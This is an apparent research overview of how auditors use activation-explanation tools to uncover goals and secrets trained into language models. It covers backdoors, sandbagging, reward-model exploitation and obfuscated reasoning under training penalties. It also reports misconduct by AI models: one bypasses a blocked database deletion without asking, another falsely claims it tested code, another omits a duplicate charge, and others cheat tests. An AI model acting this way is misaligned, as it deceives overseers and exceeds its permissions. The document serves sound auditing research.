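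Bazzani and Mossing found a related limit. They gave Qwen a series of 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct option marked, then one with a wrong option marked. Opus 4.8 read the NLA's explanation of Qwen's activation at the last mark and judged whether the mark had caused Qwen's wrong answer. Opus's accuracy improved early in NLA training but then stayed flat, and adding activations from more layers and earlier tokens to the NLA's input didn't help. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done otherwise.

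Sood's probes show that at least some of this information is present, especially in the second row of the table. But a probe could succeed by detecting that the model was unsure about a question and therefore easy to sway, even if the activations didn't represent that it had been swayed. In that case, an explanation could accurately describe the uncertainty without mentioning the influence.

Sood also tested whether training rewards the verbalizer for reporting the influence. He took 200 explanations and added a sentence saying either that the user's opinion had influenced the model or that it hadn't. The true sentence helped the reconstructor no more than the false one. He proposes adding a separate reward for reporting the influence, which would show whether the explanations omit it because of the training objective.

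## Do explanations reveal goals and secrets trained into a model?

Researchers who train a secret into a model know what the secret is, whereas nobody can look up whether Opus 4.6 suspected a test. Researchers call a model with a trained-in secret a model organism, after the mice and flies that biologists study in place of people. They can give the model to an auditor who doesn't know the secret and see whether a particular tool helps the auditor find it. This is a harder test than checking single explanations, because the auditor has to pick out the true and relevant explanations from everything the tool produces and work out what they mean.

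### A model that exploits its reward model

Developers often train language models with a reward model, which scores responses by how much people would like them. If the reward model has biases, the language model may learn to exploit them. Anthropic deliberately trained a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 to do this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the first stage of training included synthetic documents about an invented University of Oxford paper, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. Some are harmless, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, but others are harmful, such as an aversion to telling people to see a doctor. In the second stage, the model learned to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal this.

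Fraser-Taliente and colleagues counted an audit as a success only if it established the root cause, that the model knew its quirks to be documented biases of reward models. Noticing a quirk, such as chocolate in an omelette recipe, was not enough. The auditor could establish the root cause by naming the Oxford study, finding the synthetic documents, or citing internal evidence in which the model's quirks appear as cases of reward-model bias.

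Claude Opus 4.6 graded the audits. An earlier version of the grading rules gave too little credit for internal evidence, so the researchers added a clause for it. They then graded 22 audits by hand, adjusted the rules until Opus's grades agreed with their own, and used the final rules for every audit. The new clause is reasonable, but it gives more credit to the kind of evidence that NLAs produce. Also, agreement on the 22 audits used for tuning doesn't show how well Opus grades other audits.

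### What the auditing agents found

Earlier auditors had done well at this task. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) recounts that three of four human teams found the hidden goal. In 2025, *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* introduced an AI agent that also found it, using chat, data analysis and interpretability tools. But these successes depended on the organism's training data. The agent could find the goal with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the organism, but not with one whose training data left out the Oxford documents. The autoencoder may therefore have worked mainly as a way to search for documents that revealed the goal.

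Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained an NLA and a sparse autoencoder only on generic text and gave them to an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic reports that among agents without access to the training data, those with the NLA won 12 to 15 percent of the time and those without it won less than 3 percent, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the model to show a quirk, ran the NLA on the response, and found explanations that described the behavior as a known reward-model bias.

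The NLA clearly helped, but most audits still failed. At a win rate of 12 percent, ten independent audits would have about a 72 percent chance of at least one win (1 − 0.88¹⁰), but the auditor would then have to recognize which of the ten was right.

When agents could search all of the organism's training data, the NLA again raised the win rate. The sparse autoencoder didn't reliably help in any setup. The autoencoder found features for single biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for reward-model bias in general. Agents that could search only the first-stage data did better than agents that could search everything. They often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost at once. Agents with all the data mostly looked in the second stage because they expected misalignment to come from there. With only the first-stage data, the NLA didn't help and was almost a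 distraction.

The NLA also didn't significantly raise the number of quirks agents found. It mainly helped them connect a quirk they had already seen to reward-model bias.

The result depended on which layer the NLA read. The successful NLA read a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier research had located a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs for a layer two thirds of the way through often mentioned specific biases but never reward models. The researchers' other Claude NLAs read that later layer, so an auditor who did the same would probably have missed the root cause. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model wouldn't have earlier research to guide the choice of layer.

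It is also unclear where the information came from. The verbalizer started as a copy of the organism, so it had also learned about the Oxford study and could name it from memory. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that NLA training drew out knowledge the organism already had. The failure at the later layer suggests that the activation matters, since a verbalizer that mentioned reward models regardless of the activation would presumably do so at any layer. Giving the same verbalizer activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 would test this more directly. An auditor who only wants to find the goal may not need to know the source, but anyone who takes the explanation as evidence of what the model was representing at that token does.

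### Models that keep a secret

*Activation Oracles* tested oracles on three kinds of organism with simpler secrets. The first kind gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never states it. Each of the 20 models of this kind had its own word, which didn't appear in its training data. The second kind has learned that its user is male or female and denies knowing this. The third follows extra instructions that arrive in Base64, a standard way of encoding data as text, and never reveals them.

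The developers trained the oracles only on activations from the original models, before anyone added a secret. They then gave the oracles activations from a prompt that didn't contain the answer and asked a direct question, such as "What is the secret word?" They compared the oracles with the best results from an earlier study. That study's white-box methods, which use a model's internals, included sparse autoencoders and the logit lens, which converts an intermediate activation into next-token scores. Its best black-box method, which doesn't use internals, made the model continue a user message that began with words like "The secret is".

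On the secret word, the oracle was right 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best white-box method. On the hidden instructions, the figures were 59 and 52 percent. The oracle also beat the white-box methods on the user's gender. It matched or beat the black-box methods on two of the three tasks, but Anthropic notes that prompting did better on the hidden instructions.

The secret-word result is the best evidence that the oracle was reading information from the model, because the prompt doesn't contain the word and a random guess would almost never be right. Still, the oracle gave the wrong word about 80 percent of the time. The gender result is harder to interpret because guessing would succeed half the time. Scores on the gender task also varied with training settings. An oracle trained only on LatentQA's questions scored 91 percent with the best learning rate and 65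 percent with the second best, and an auditor who doesn't know the secret can't tell which setting to trust.

In a fourth test, the oracle described how each fine-tuned model's activations differed from the original model's. The fine-tuned models had learned to give bad advice about finance, medicine or extreme sports. An auditing agent that read the oracle's descriptions scored about 2 out of 5, which means it usually identified the subject of the training. An existing white-box method did equally well, and black-box methods did slightly worse.

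### Asking a model what fine-tuning changed

An auditor can also ask a fine-tuned model directly how it differs from the original, but untrained models answer this badly. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, trained an adapter to make the answers better. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that a developer can add to a model. They fine-tuned thousands of copies *M*ᵢ of a model, each with a known change *y*ᵢ, and trained one adapter *A* to minimize

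loss = average of −log *P*(*y*ᵢ | question, *M*ᵢ + *A*)

The loss is low when every copy assigns high probability to the correct description of its own change. The researchers then added the adapter to copies that were not used to train it.

In the main test, each copy was trained to act like a fan of a topic, such as the NBA, but only when a message began with a secret three-digit code. A judge rated the answers from 1 to 5. Asking Qwen3-4B what topic it had been trained on scored 1.21, and guessing from its answers to 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38. With the adapter, the score was 4.76, even without the code. The score stayed at 4.58 or higher when the trigger was an invisible character instead.

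This test avoids the problem of text inversion because the question contains no clue to the topic. But the adapter worked only on the task it was trained for. An adapter trained on topics scored 1.25 at summarizing news stories that a model had learned, while one trained on news scored 4.22.

Goel and colleagues also trained adapters to name the secret code that triggers the hidden behavior, but the adapters got none of 500 right, which is consistent with guessing. The researchers suggest that a model may be able to recognize a code without being able to produce it, much as a website can check a password against a scrambled copy without knowing the password. An auditor would then learn what a model is hiding but not what triggers it.

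*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and a much wider range of hidden behaviors, and added training that favored accurate descriptions over invented ones. With the adapter, a Llama version of the reward-model organism reported 16 of the 52 biases over 100 general questions, compared with 2 without it. One of the 16 was a bias that the organism had only read about. But its answers never mentioned trying to please a reward model. The NLA, by contrast, helped identify the root cause but didn't increase the number of quirks found. The organisms and procedures differ, so this isn't a direct comparison, but an auditor might want both tools.

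The adapter's main weakness is that it tends to report the behaviors it was trained to report even in models that don't have them. Shenoy and colleagues tested it on two models that deliberately do badly on evaluations (sandbagging), which ten other methods had failed to detect reliably. The adapter produced claims of sandbagging in 33.0 percent of these models' responses, compared with 15.8 percent of responses from similar models that don't sandbag. If one model in ten sandbagged, only about 19 percent of such claims would come from a sandbagging model. Comparing rates over many responses is more informative, but requires similar models that are known not to sandbag.

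### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviors

Results from one or two organisms may depend on how they were made. AuditBench, a benchmark that Sheshadri and colleagues released in 2026, has 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B with 14 hidden behaviors, including flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's interests, and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. The researchers planted each behavior in two ways, training some models on conversations that show it and others on 40,000 documents that describe it. They then used two kinds of training to stop the models from confessing. The milder kind used only examples of good concealment, while the stronger kind also penalized confessions.

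The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in each test it had at most one other kind of tool. It made ten guesses at the end, and the audit counted as a success if any of them was right. This rule is generous, since a real auditor would have to follow up all ten.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5 percent of the time. The three best tools were all black-box. In each, a second model wrote many prompts at once, and the target model had to continue plain text (58.0 percent), write the user's message (53.2 percent) or continue a response whose first words were already fixed (51.6 percent). White-box tools helped in only one of the four groups of models:

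| How the behavior was planted | Training against confession | Average effect of five white-box tools, compared with chat alone |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | Success rose from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Conversations | Milder | Almost no change |
| Documents | Stronger | 3.5 percentage points worse |
| Conversations | Stronger | 3.8 percentage points worse |

A tool can lower an agent's success rate by wasting its effort. One white-box tool steered the model toward honesty, and the model often admitted to misalignment it didn't have. Agents investigated these false confessions, and their success rate fell to 22.3 percent. Agents can also fail to use good evidence. Some models cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the known tests. Sparse autoencoder features pointed to the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the agents asked general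 questions about coding and missed the cheating.

In some cases access to internals helped a lot. One model was skeptical of AI regulation, and the agent discovered this in 1 of 16 audits with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, 14 with an activation oracle and 15 with a black-box tool. The researchers had used this model while developing their tools, so the white-box tools may do better on it than on other models. None of the white-box tools helped to find the favoritism toward Anthropic's researchers, but having the model write user messages revealed it in 14 or 15 of 16 audits. In the messages it wrote, the user often claimed to work at Anthropic.

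The benchmark may understate what oracles can do, because the agent couldn't ask the oracle its own questions. It had to find the useful answers among responses to one fixed question, asked five times at every token of 50 general prompts. An agent that could test a suspicion by asking a specific question might do better, though the question might also suggest the answer to the oracle.

Introspection adapters have the highest reported success rate. Shenoy and colleagues found that agents with an adapter succeeded in 59 percent of audits, compared with 53 percent for the next-best tool and 44 percent for the best white-box method. But Sheshadri and colleagues report 58 percent for their best black-box tool, which would reduce the lead to one point if the two sets of audits are comparable.

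Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026), in *WaXup*, found that Goel and colleagues' method is fragile when the models being audited were fine-tuned with different settings from the ones in its training set. Part of the problem is that the adapter memorizes its training models. To get more of them without further fine-tuning, they averaged the weights of two existing models:

*θ* = *λθ*₁ + (1 − *λ*)*θ*₂

Here *λ* is a random number between 0 and 1. The averaged model tends to keep some of both behaviors, so the adapter learns to describe both. On AuditBench, this raised the rate of correct descriptions by 4.7 percentage points.

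### Are the secrets too easy to read?

Training a model on a single subject may make its secret unusually visible. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran fine-tuned models and their originals on 10,000 random web texts. For each of the first five tokens, they computed the average difference between the two models' activations:

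*δ* = average of (*h* after fine-tuning − *h* before)

When the researchers converted *δ* into words or used it for steering, the subject of the fine-tuning was often obvious, even though the texts had nothing to do with it. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the words included "culinary", and steering made the model write recipes.

They gave this evidence to an agent based on GPT-5 and tested it on 33 organisms. The agent identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning for 91 percent of them, with five chances to question the models. An agent that could only chat with the models identified it for 39 percent, with 50 chances. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace of this kind.

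The researchers think the models overfit. If every training text is about cake, a model can do slightly better by always favoring words about cake. Mixing in unrelated text removes this advantage. Adding one unrelated text for every ten about the planted subject weakened the traces considerably, and with equal amounts the agents could no longer identify the subject on average. However, some models also learned the planted facts less well.

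The pattern in AuditBench fits this objection. White-box tools helped only with models trained on documents, all of which described the hidden behavior. The other models were trained on conversations, half of them ordinary, and with those models the tools made almost no difference or made results worse. The pattern isn't conclusive, because the models trained on documents were also easier to audit with black-box tools.

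The objection applies less to some other results. General chat made up 90 percent of the training data for the models hiding a word or the user's gender, and the oracle still found the word in 21 percent of cases. The reward-model organism has dozens of quirks with a common cause, which is closer to what auditors worry about. But its makers wrote the documents that define its goal, in words an NLA could easily repeat. A goal that emerged by accident during ordinary training might not be described anywhere in the data. Anthropic calls the auditing test a toy model of misalignment and interprets the results cautiously.

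Using language models as auditors and graders adds further uncertainty. Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and a more capable auditor might have made better use of the evidence about cheating on programming problems. But a more capable auditor may also have learned the answer from its training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose Sonnet 4.6 because it had no knowledge of the original paper on the organism, and newer models may well have been trained on text about it.

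Minder and colleagues repeated their grading with models from three companies and found that the choice of grader made little difference. This suggests that models are consistent when they compare a guess with a known answer, but they can only give credit for the answer they were given. Llama already had quirks before anyone planted a behavior in it, and an AuditBench agent that reported one of these instead of the planted behavior would have failed, even though the quirk was real.

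## Which errors would mislead a safety auditor?

Auditors of model organisms could be graded because the secret they were looking for had been planted. The auditor of a new model has no known answer to compare an explanation with, but still has to decide whether to investigate further, retrain the model or approve its release. How much an error matters depends on which decision it changes. An invented quotation does little harm if the auditor has the transcript to check it against. An invented motive is worse, because the transcript may not contradict it.

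Denamganaï makes the related point that any monitor reading activations can only outperform someone reading the transcript on questions the transcript leaves open. On those questions, an auditor can't use the transcript to catch the monitor's errors.

| What the auditor does | A typical error behind it | Where it has occurred | A check that would catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pursues a false alarm | The explanation reports a behavior or motive that the model doesn't have | An introspection adapter claimed sandbagging in 15.8 percent of responses from models that don't sandbag | Run the tool on similar cases known to be harmless |
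| Misses a real problem | The explanations the auditor reads don't mention it | In the blackmail test, the NLA measure was lower than the rate of suspicion that Opus 4.6 voiced | Plant a known case and count how often the tool finds it |
| Blames the wrong cause | The verbalizer supplies a plausible answer of its own | LatentQA named the country that a name suggested instead of the one the target had learned | Change the supposed cause and see whether the behavior changes |
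| Certifies a model on a meaningless score | The score doesn't depend on whether the text is true | A rule that ignored the labels outscored judges that had read them | Repeat the test without the label or the activation |

### An alarming phrase

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a long task in which the model could leave notes for its own later sessions. While it wrote these notes, NLA explanations included the term "self-preservation". An auditor worried about models resisting shutdown could easily mistake this for evidence that the model wanted to survive.

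Anthropic noted that the explanations used "self-preservation" to describe the notes, not to express a first-person desire. It considered the finding worth watching but not concerning in itself. This wording is fairly weak evidence, though, because the verbalizer learned its descriptive style from Claude's summaries of texts. A better check would be to have the model write the same notes for a human colleague. If "self-preservation" still appears, the verbalizer probably applies the term to any notes that carry information forward.

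Even a tool that rarely makes such errors can produce many false alarms. Suppose one explanation in a thousand wrongly mentions a test, and the auditor flags a transcript if any of 50 explanations does. If the errors are independent, the share of harmless transcripts flagged is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.049

So a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent per token becomes about 5 percent per transcript.

Whether 5 percent is acceptable depends on how common the real problem is. Suppose 100 of 10,000 transcripts contain a hidden motive. The tool detects 60 of these and wrongly flags 396 (4 percent) of the others.

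| Transcripts | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 with the hidden motive | 60 | 40 |
| 9,900 without it | 396 | 9,504 |

Only 60 of the 456 flags, about 13 percent, are real. The auditor would investigate seven or eight transcripts for each real case found, and would still miss 40 real cases. This example uses the false-alarm rate that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured on Claude Code transcripts, although their sample was small.

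### Reading the wrong tokens

Now suppose a hidden thought is present at 20 of a response's 4,000 tokens. A random sample of 50 tokens misses all 20 with a probability of about

(1 − 20/4,000)⁵⁰ = 0.995⁵⁰ ≈ 0.78

The auditor therefore has a 78 percent chance of missing the thought, even if the verbalizer would have described it correctly at all 20 tokens.

Reading more tokens lowers the chance of a miss, but it takes about 600 to reduce it to 5 percent. With the same false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent per token, the auditor would then wrongly flag about 45 percent of harmless transcripts. The auditor would also have some 300,000 tokens of explanation to read for one response, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation. They consider it impractical to read every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens, and audits often involve transcripts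 of that length.

If the 20 tokens form a single passage, the auditor can do better by reading the explanation of every tenth token. This takes 400 explanations and always includes two from the passage, so the auditor can require two neighboring explanations to agree before flagging a transcript. If errors were independent, this rule would wrongly flag only about one harmless transcript in 2,500. But a verbalizer can make the same mistake at several tokens in a row, so the auditor would have to measure the actual rate of false flags on harmless transcripts.

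A random sample can also leave out the most informative token. In the audits of the organism that exploits its reward model, explanations mentioned reward-model bias most often at the token that introduces the assistant's reply. The measure of evaluation awareness samples tokens from the response, so using it in these audits would probably have missed that token.

The choice of layer also matters. Explanations from NLAs for a later layer of the same organism never mentioned reward models. Such an NLA might still reconstruct its own layer's activations well, so an auditor could not detect the omission from its reconstruction score. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran NLAs from different stages of training on nine prompts, mentions of the organism's secret generally increased with training, but they spiked about halfway through for reasons the researchers could not explain. They suggest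 that the spike may be noise in how they counted mentions, or that an NLA's ability to report any one concept does not improve steadily. An auditor could reduce both risks by reading several layers and keeping NLAs from more than one stage of training, though this would take more resources.

### What a model can't put into words

A backdoor is a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger, such as an unusual phrase. A model must process the trigger to react to it, but may be unable to describe it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues speculate that this problem could affect every method that turns activations into text. The adapters that Goel and colleagues trained show what it could look like, since they named the topic of a hidden behavior but none of 500 trigger codes. Methods that look for patterns in the activations without describing them might still detect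 a trigger.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that the problem doesn't seem to have hindered their own audits so far. This is only mildly reassuring, because when nobody knows the answer, an auditor who relies on explanations can't notice what they leave out. In the organism audits the researchers did know the answer, but it was an idea that thousands of words of training text had described. A trigger that the model learned only by reacting to it would be a harder test.

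Reconstruction scores are unlikely to reveal the omission. They are averages over many activations, so if a trigger affects one activation in 10,000, the explanations could omit it entirely with almost no effect on the score. Even a good NLA also leaves a substantial part of the variance unexplained (a fifth at an FVE of 0.8), and the trace of a trigger could be in that part.

To test for this blind spot, an auditor could plant a trigger in a copy of the model and train a probe to tell activations with the trigger from those without it. If the probe succeeds but the explanations are the same in both cases, the NLA's explanations can't capture that kind of information. The auditor should then use probes to look for backdoors and not treat the absence of a backdoor from the explanations as evidence that the model has none.

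### Mistaking the cause

In another example from the Opus 5 card, the model tried to delete rows from a production database, but a policy blocked it. In its visible reasoning, the model considered using a workaround or handing the operation back to the user, then used the workaround without asking. According to the NLA's explanations, the model believed just before it acted that the user had already approved the deletion, but the transcript contains no such approval.

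If the explanations mention approval because the model wrongly believed it had approval, its developer might train it to check for approval. That training would address the wrong problem if the model knew it had no approval. The explanations could also mention approval because the model was considering whether to ask for it.

An auditor could test this by adding a sentence to the transcript stating that the user has not approved the deletion. If the model still uses the workaround, a mistaken belief was probably not the main cause. If it stops, the result is less clear, because the sentence also acts as a warning.

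Auditors can also introduce a wrong cause through the questions they ask. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned their verbalizer for Opus 4.6 into an activation oracle and asked it about cases in which the model had deliberately given a poor answer. Their questions included an open one, "Why did the assistant answer with this?", and one that suggested a cause, "Did the assistant answer this way out of ethical concern?" Simple wording changes like this shifted scores by about 10 percent in either direction.

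In one of these cases, the user asked about bypassing electronic locks, and the oracle made up an explanation about memorable brand names. The researchers find an oracle's made-up explanations harder to recognize than an NLA's, because the question gives the oracle something to build a plausible answer around. An auditor can test for this by suggesting a different cause, such as that the model answered poorly because it lacked knowledge of the subject. If the oracle agrees with both suggestions, its answers aren't evidence for either cause.

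An auditor does not ask an NLA questions, but the NLA's training can still bias its explanations. The researchers acknowledge that their instructions for the warm-start summaries were deliberately leading, and they expect this to have introduced unknown biases, which they did not study carefully. For example, a verbalizer may describe a "thought" or an "expectation" where the activation encodes only a topic. Training seems to remove a bias that is the same in every summary, like the one about Carthage, but not necessarily one that varies with the text.

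### Approving a model because nothing turned up

An auditor might also find nothing alarming in the explanations from an NLA that rebuilds activations well. Good reconstruction is weak evidence that the explanations are true, as the NLA trained on deliberately false summaries showed. A perfect score for matching explanations to activations wouldn't prove them true either, since the NLA in Denamganaï's experiment had one but barely separated true claims from false ones.

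The experiment compared two versions of an explanation. Auditors usually have a harder task, because they normally read only one and have to decide whether to believe it. Denamganaï notes that this requires an absolute threshold instead of a comparison. The verbalizer also isn't given the alternatives the auditor is considering. If the auditor wants to know whether a model deleted a file by mistake or on purpose, an explanation that mentions only the deletion is compatible with both.

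The absence of flags can also seem more reassuring than it is. Suppose the auditor checks 50 transcripts with a tool that detects 60 percent of real cases, and it flags none. If a share *p* of all transcripts has the problem, the chance of this result, ignoring false alarms, is

(1 − 0.6*p*)⁵⁰

The chance of a clean result on 50 transcripts is still 5 percent when *p* is 0.097, so a clean result can't rule out a problem in nearly one transcript in ten. The auditor also needs to measure the detection rate on planted cases that resemble the suspected problem, because a tool that detects nothing would give the same clean result.

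### Training a model against its explanations

If a developer penalizes a model whenever a verbalizer reports deception, training can lower the penalty in two ways. The model can become less deceptive, or it can represent deception in a form that the verbalizer doesn't describe. The penalty is the same in both cases, so it doesn't favor the first over the second. In the second case, the model is still deceptive, but the developer no longer gets a warning.

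Google's report *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 13, 2026) describes a similar case. During a training run, developers accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to a model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Anyone who counted only the mentions would have overestimated the improvement. Google cites this case to explain why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

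The result is about written reasoning, not activations. Training can change the wording of a model's reasoning directly because that reasoning is part of the output. Activations might be harder to disguise because the model needs them to compute its output. But a verbalizer reports only part of what an activation contains, so a small change to the activation might be enough to keep something out of the report.

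For now, the compute required limits the use of NLAs in this way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it infeasible to run one on every token while a production model trains. Probes need much less compute, and a penalty based on a probe would create the same incentive. A developer could also create a weaker form of that incentive by training several versions of a model and releasing the one with the fewest alarming explanations. Correcting faulty training data that an explanation helped to find is less risky, because it doesn't reward the model for producing a particular explanation.

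Explanations might become less accurate even without a penalty, because the model changes after the NLA is trained. Anthropic's NLAs typically start from early versions of its models. They seem to work on later versions, but the researchers say they did not study this carefully. A developer can look for both problems by keeping a second tool that is not used in training decisions. If the first tool's alarms disappear but the second tool's remain, the model has probably improved less than the first tool's results indicate.

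### How Anthropic's system cards use explanations

Anthropic publishes a system card, a report on safety and capabilities, with its new models. The card for Opus 5 came out in July 2026, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, followed in September. Both describe a procedure in which an investigator based on Claude reads a transcript together with NLA explanations and looks for places where the model's internal state differs from or goes beyond what it wrote. Claude then groups the findings, and people review the groups.

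Anthropic ran this procedure on transcripts that its behavioral monitoring had already marked as concerning, so hidden motives should be more common among them. If 20 percent of the transcripts contained a hidden motive instead of 1 percent, about 79 percent of the flags from the tool in the earlier example would be correct. But the investigator doesn't see transcripts that raised no concern, where a well-hidden motive would be most likely to escape notice.

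The investigator's instructions may also encourage it to find hidden states. A good control would give it explanations from a different transcript and count how many hidden states it still reports. Neither card's section on this work describes such a control, and neither gives the number of transcripts or the share in each group. Like any language model, the explainer may also be untrustworthy.

Some of the findings add less than they seem to. An early version of Mythos 5.1 wrote a new computer opponent for a browser game and claimed that it "wins decisively" in test runs. The NLA's explanations indicated that the model "never actually ran it in the session". But the model had no tools for running code, so the transcript already shows that the claim was false. The explanations also suggest that the model knew this, which would make the claim a lie rather than a mistake. An auditor could test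 that by comparing these explanations with ones from a session in which the model did run the game.

During an expense audit, Opus 5 noticed that it might count one receipt twice, and wrote in its visible reasoning that it would include both charges and note the overlap. The explanations of its activations at those same tokens included "the grader likely won't care", though nobody had mentioned a grader. The final report gave the double-counted total without the note. This omission is consistent with the explanations, but to confirm the cause, someone would have to tell the model that the reader will check for duplicates and see whether it then includes the note.

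Anthropic uses these findings as supporting evidence in the part of each card about how far to trust the alignment assessment, which rests mostly on behavioral tests. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic concludes that the findings resemble those for earlier models and do not indicate significant misalignment. It gave such evidence more prominence in the card for the earlier Mythos 5, stating in the summary that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions and that interpretability analyses indicate it is aware that these actions are transgressive.

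The clearest caveat in the two later cards is that the activations came from early versions of the models. A motive found there could have disappeared before release, or a new one could have developed. The sections use cautious words such as "suggested" for individual examples, but the lists of findings are more direct, stating for example that Mythos 5.1 "internally knows" that it has made something up. The sections refer readers to the NLA paper but don't repeat its warning that explanations can be false.

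In the Opus 5 card, the UK AI Security Institute warns that it can't be confident that a model's good behavior in its tests represents behavior in real use, partly because models may act on suspicions of being tested that they don't voice. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

Anthropic turned the investigator's findings into a rate for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how a judge scores each audit transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or higher means that the internal evidence connects awareness of a test to a concrete choice. The judge gave a 6 or higher to 43 percent of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5.

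The true share depends on error rates that this figure doesn't include:

true share = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

A 43 percent flag rate would mean that about 70 percent of transcripts were affected if the detection rate were 60 percent and the false alarm rate 4 percent, but about 33 percent if those rates were 90 percent and 20 percent. The increase from earlier models could also come partly from better detection.

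cheema's main criticism is that the card gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changes the model's behavior. Awareness could make Mythos 5.2 more careful during tests than in real use, or it could affect choices that have nothing to do with safety. Anthropic could find out by repeating the audits with the model's representation of being tested suppressed, as it did for Opus 4.6, and reporting how much the behavior changes.
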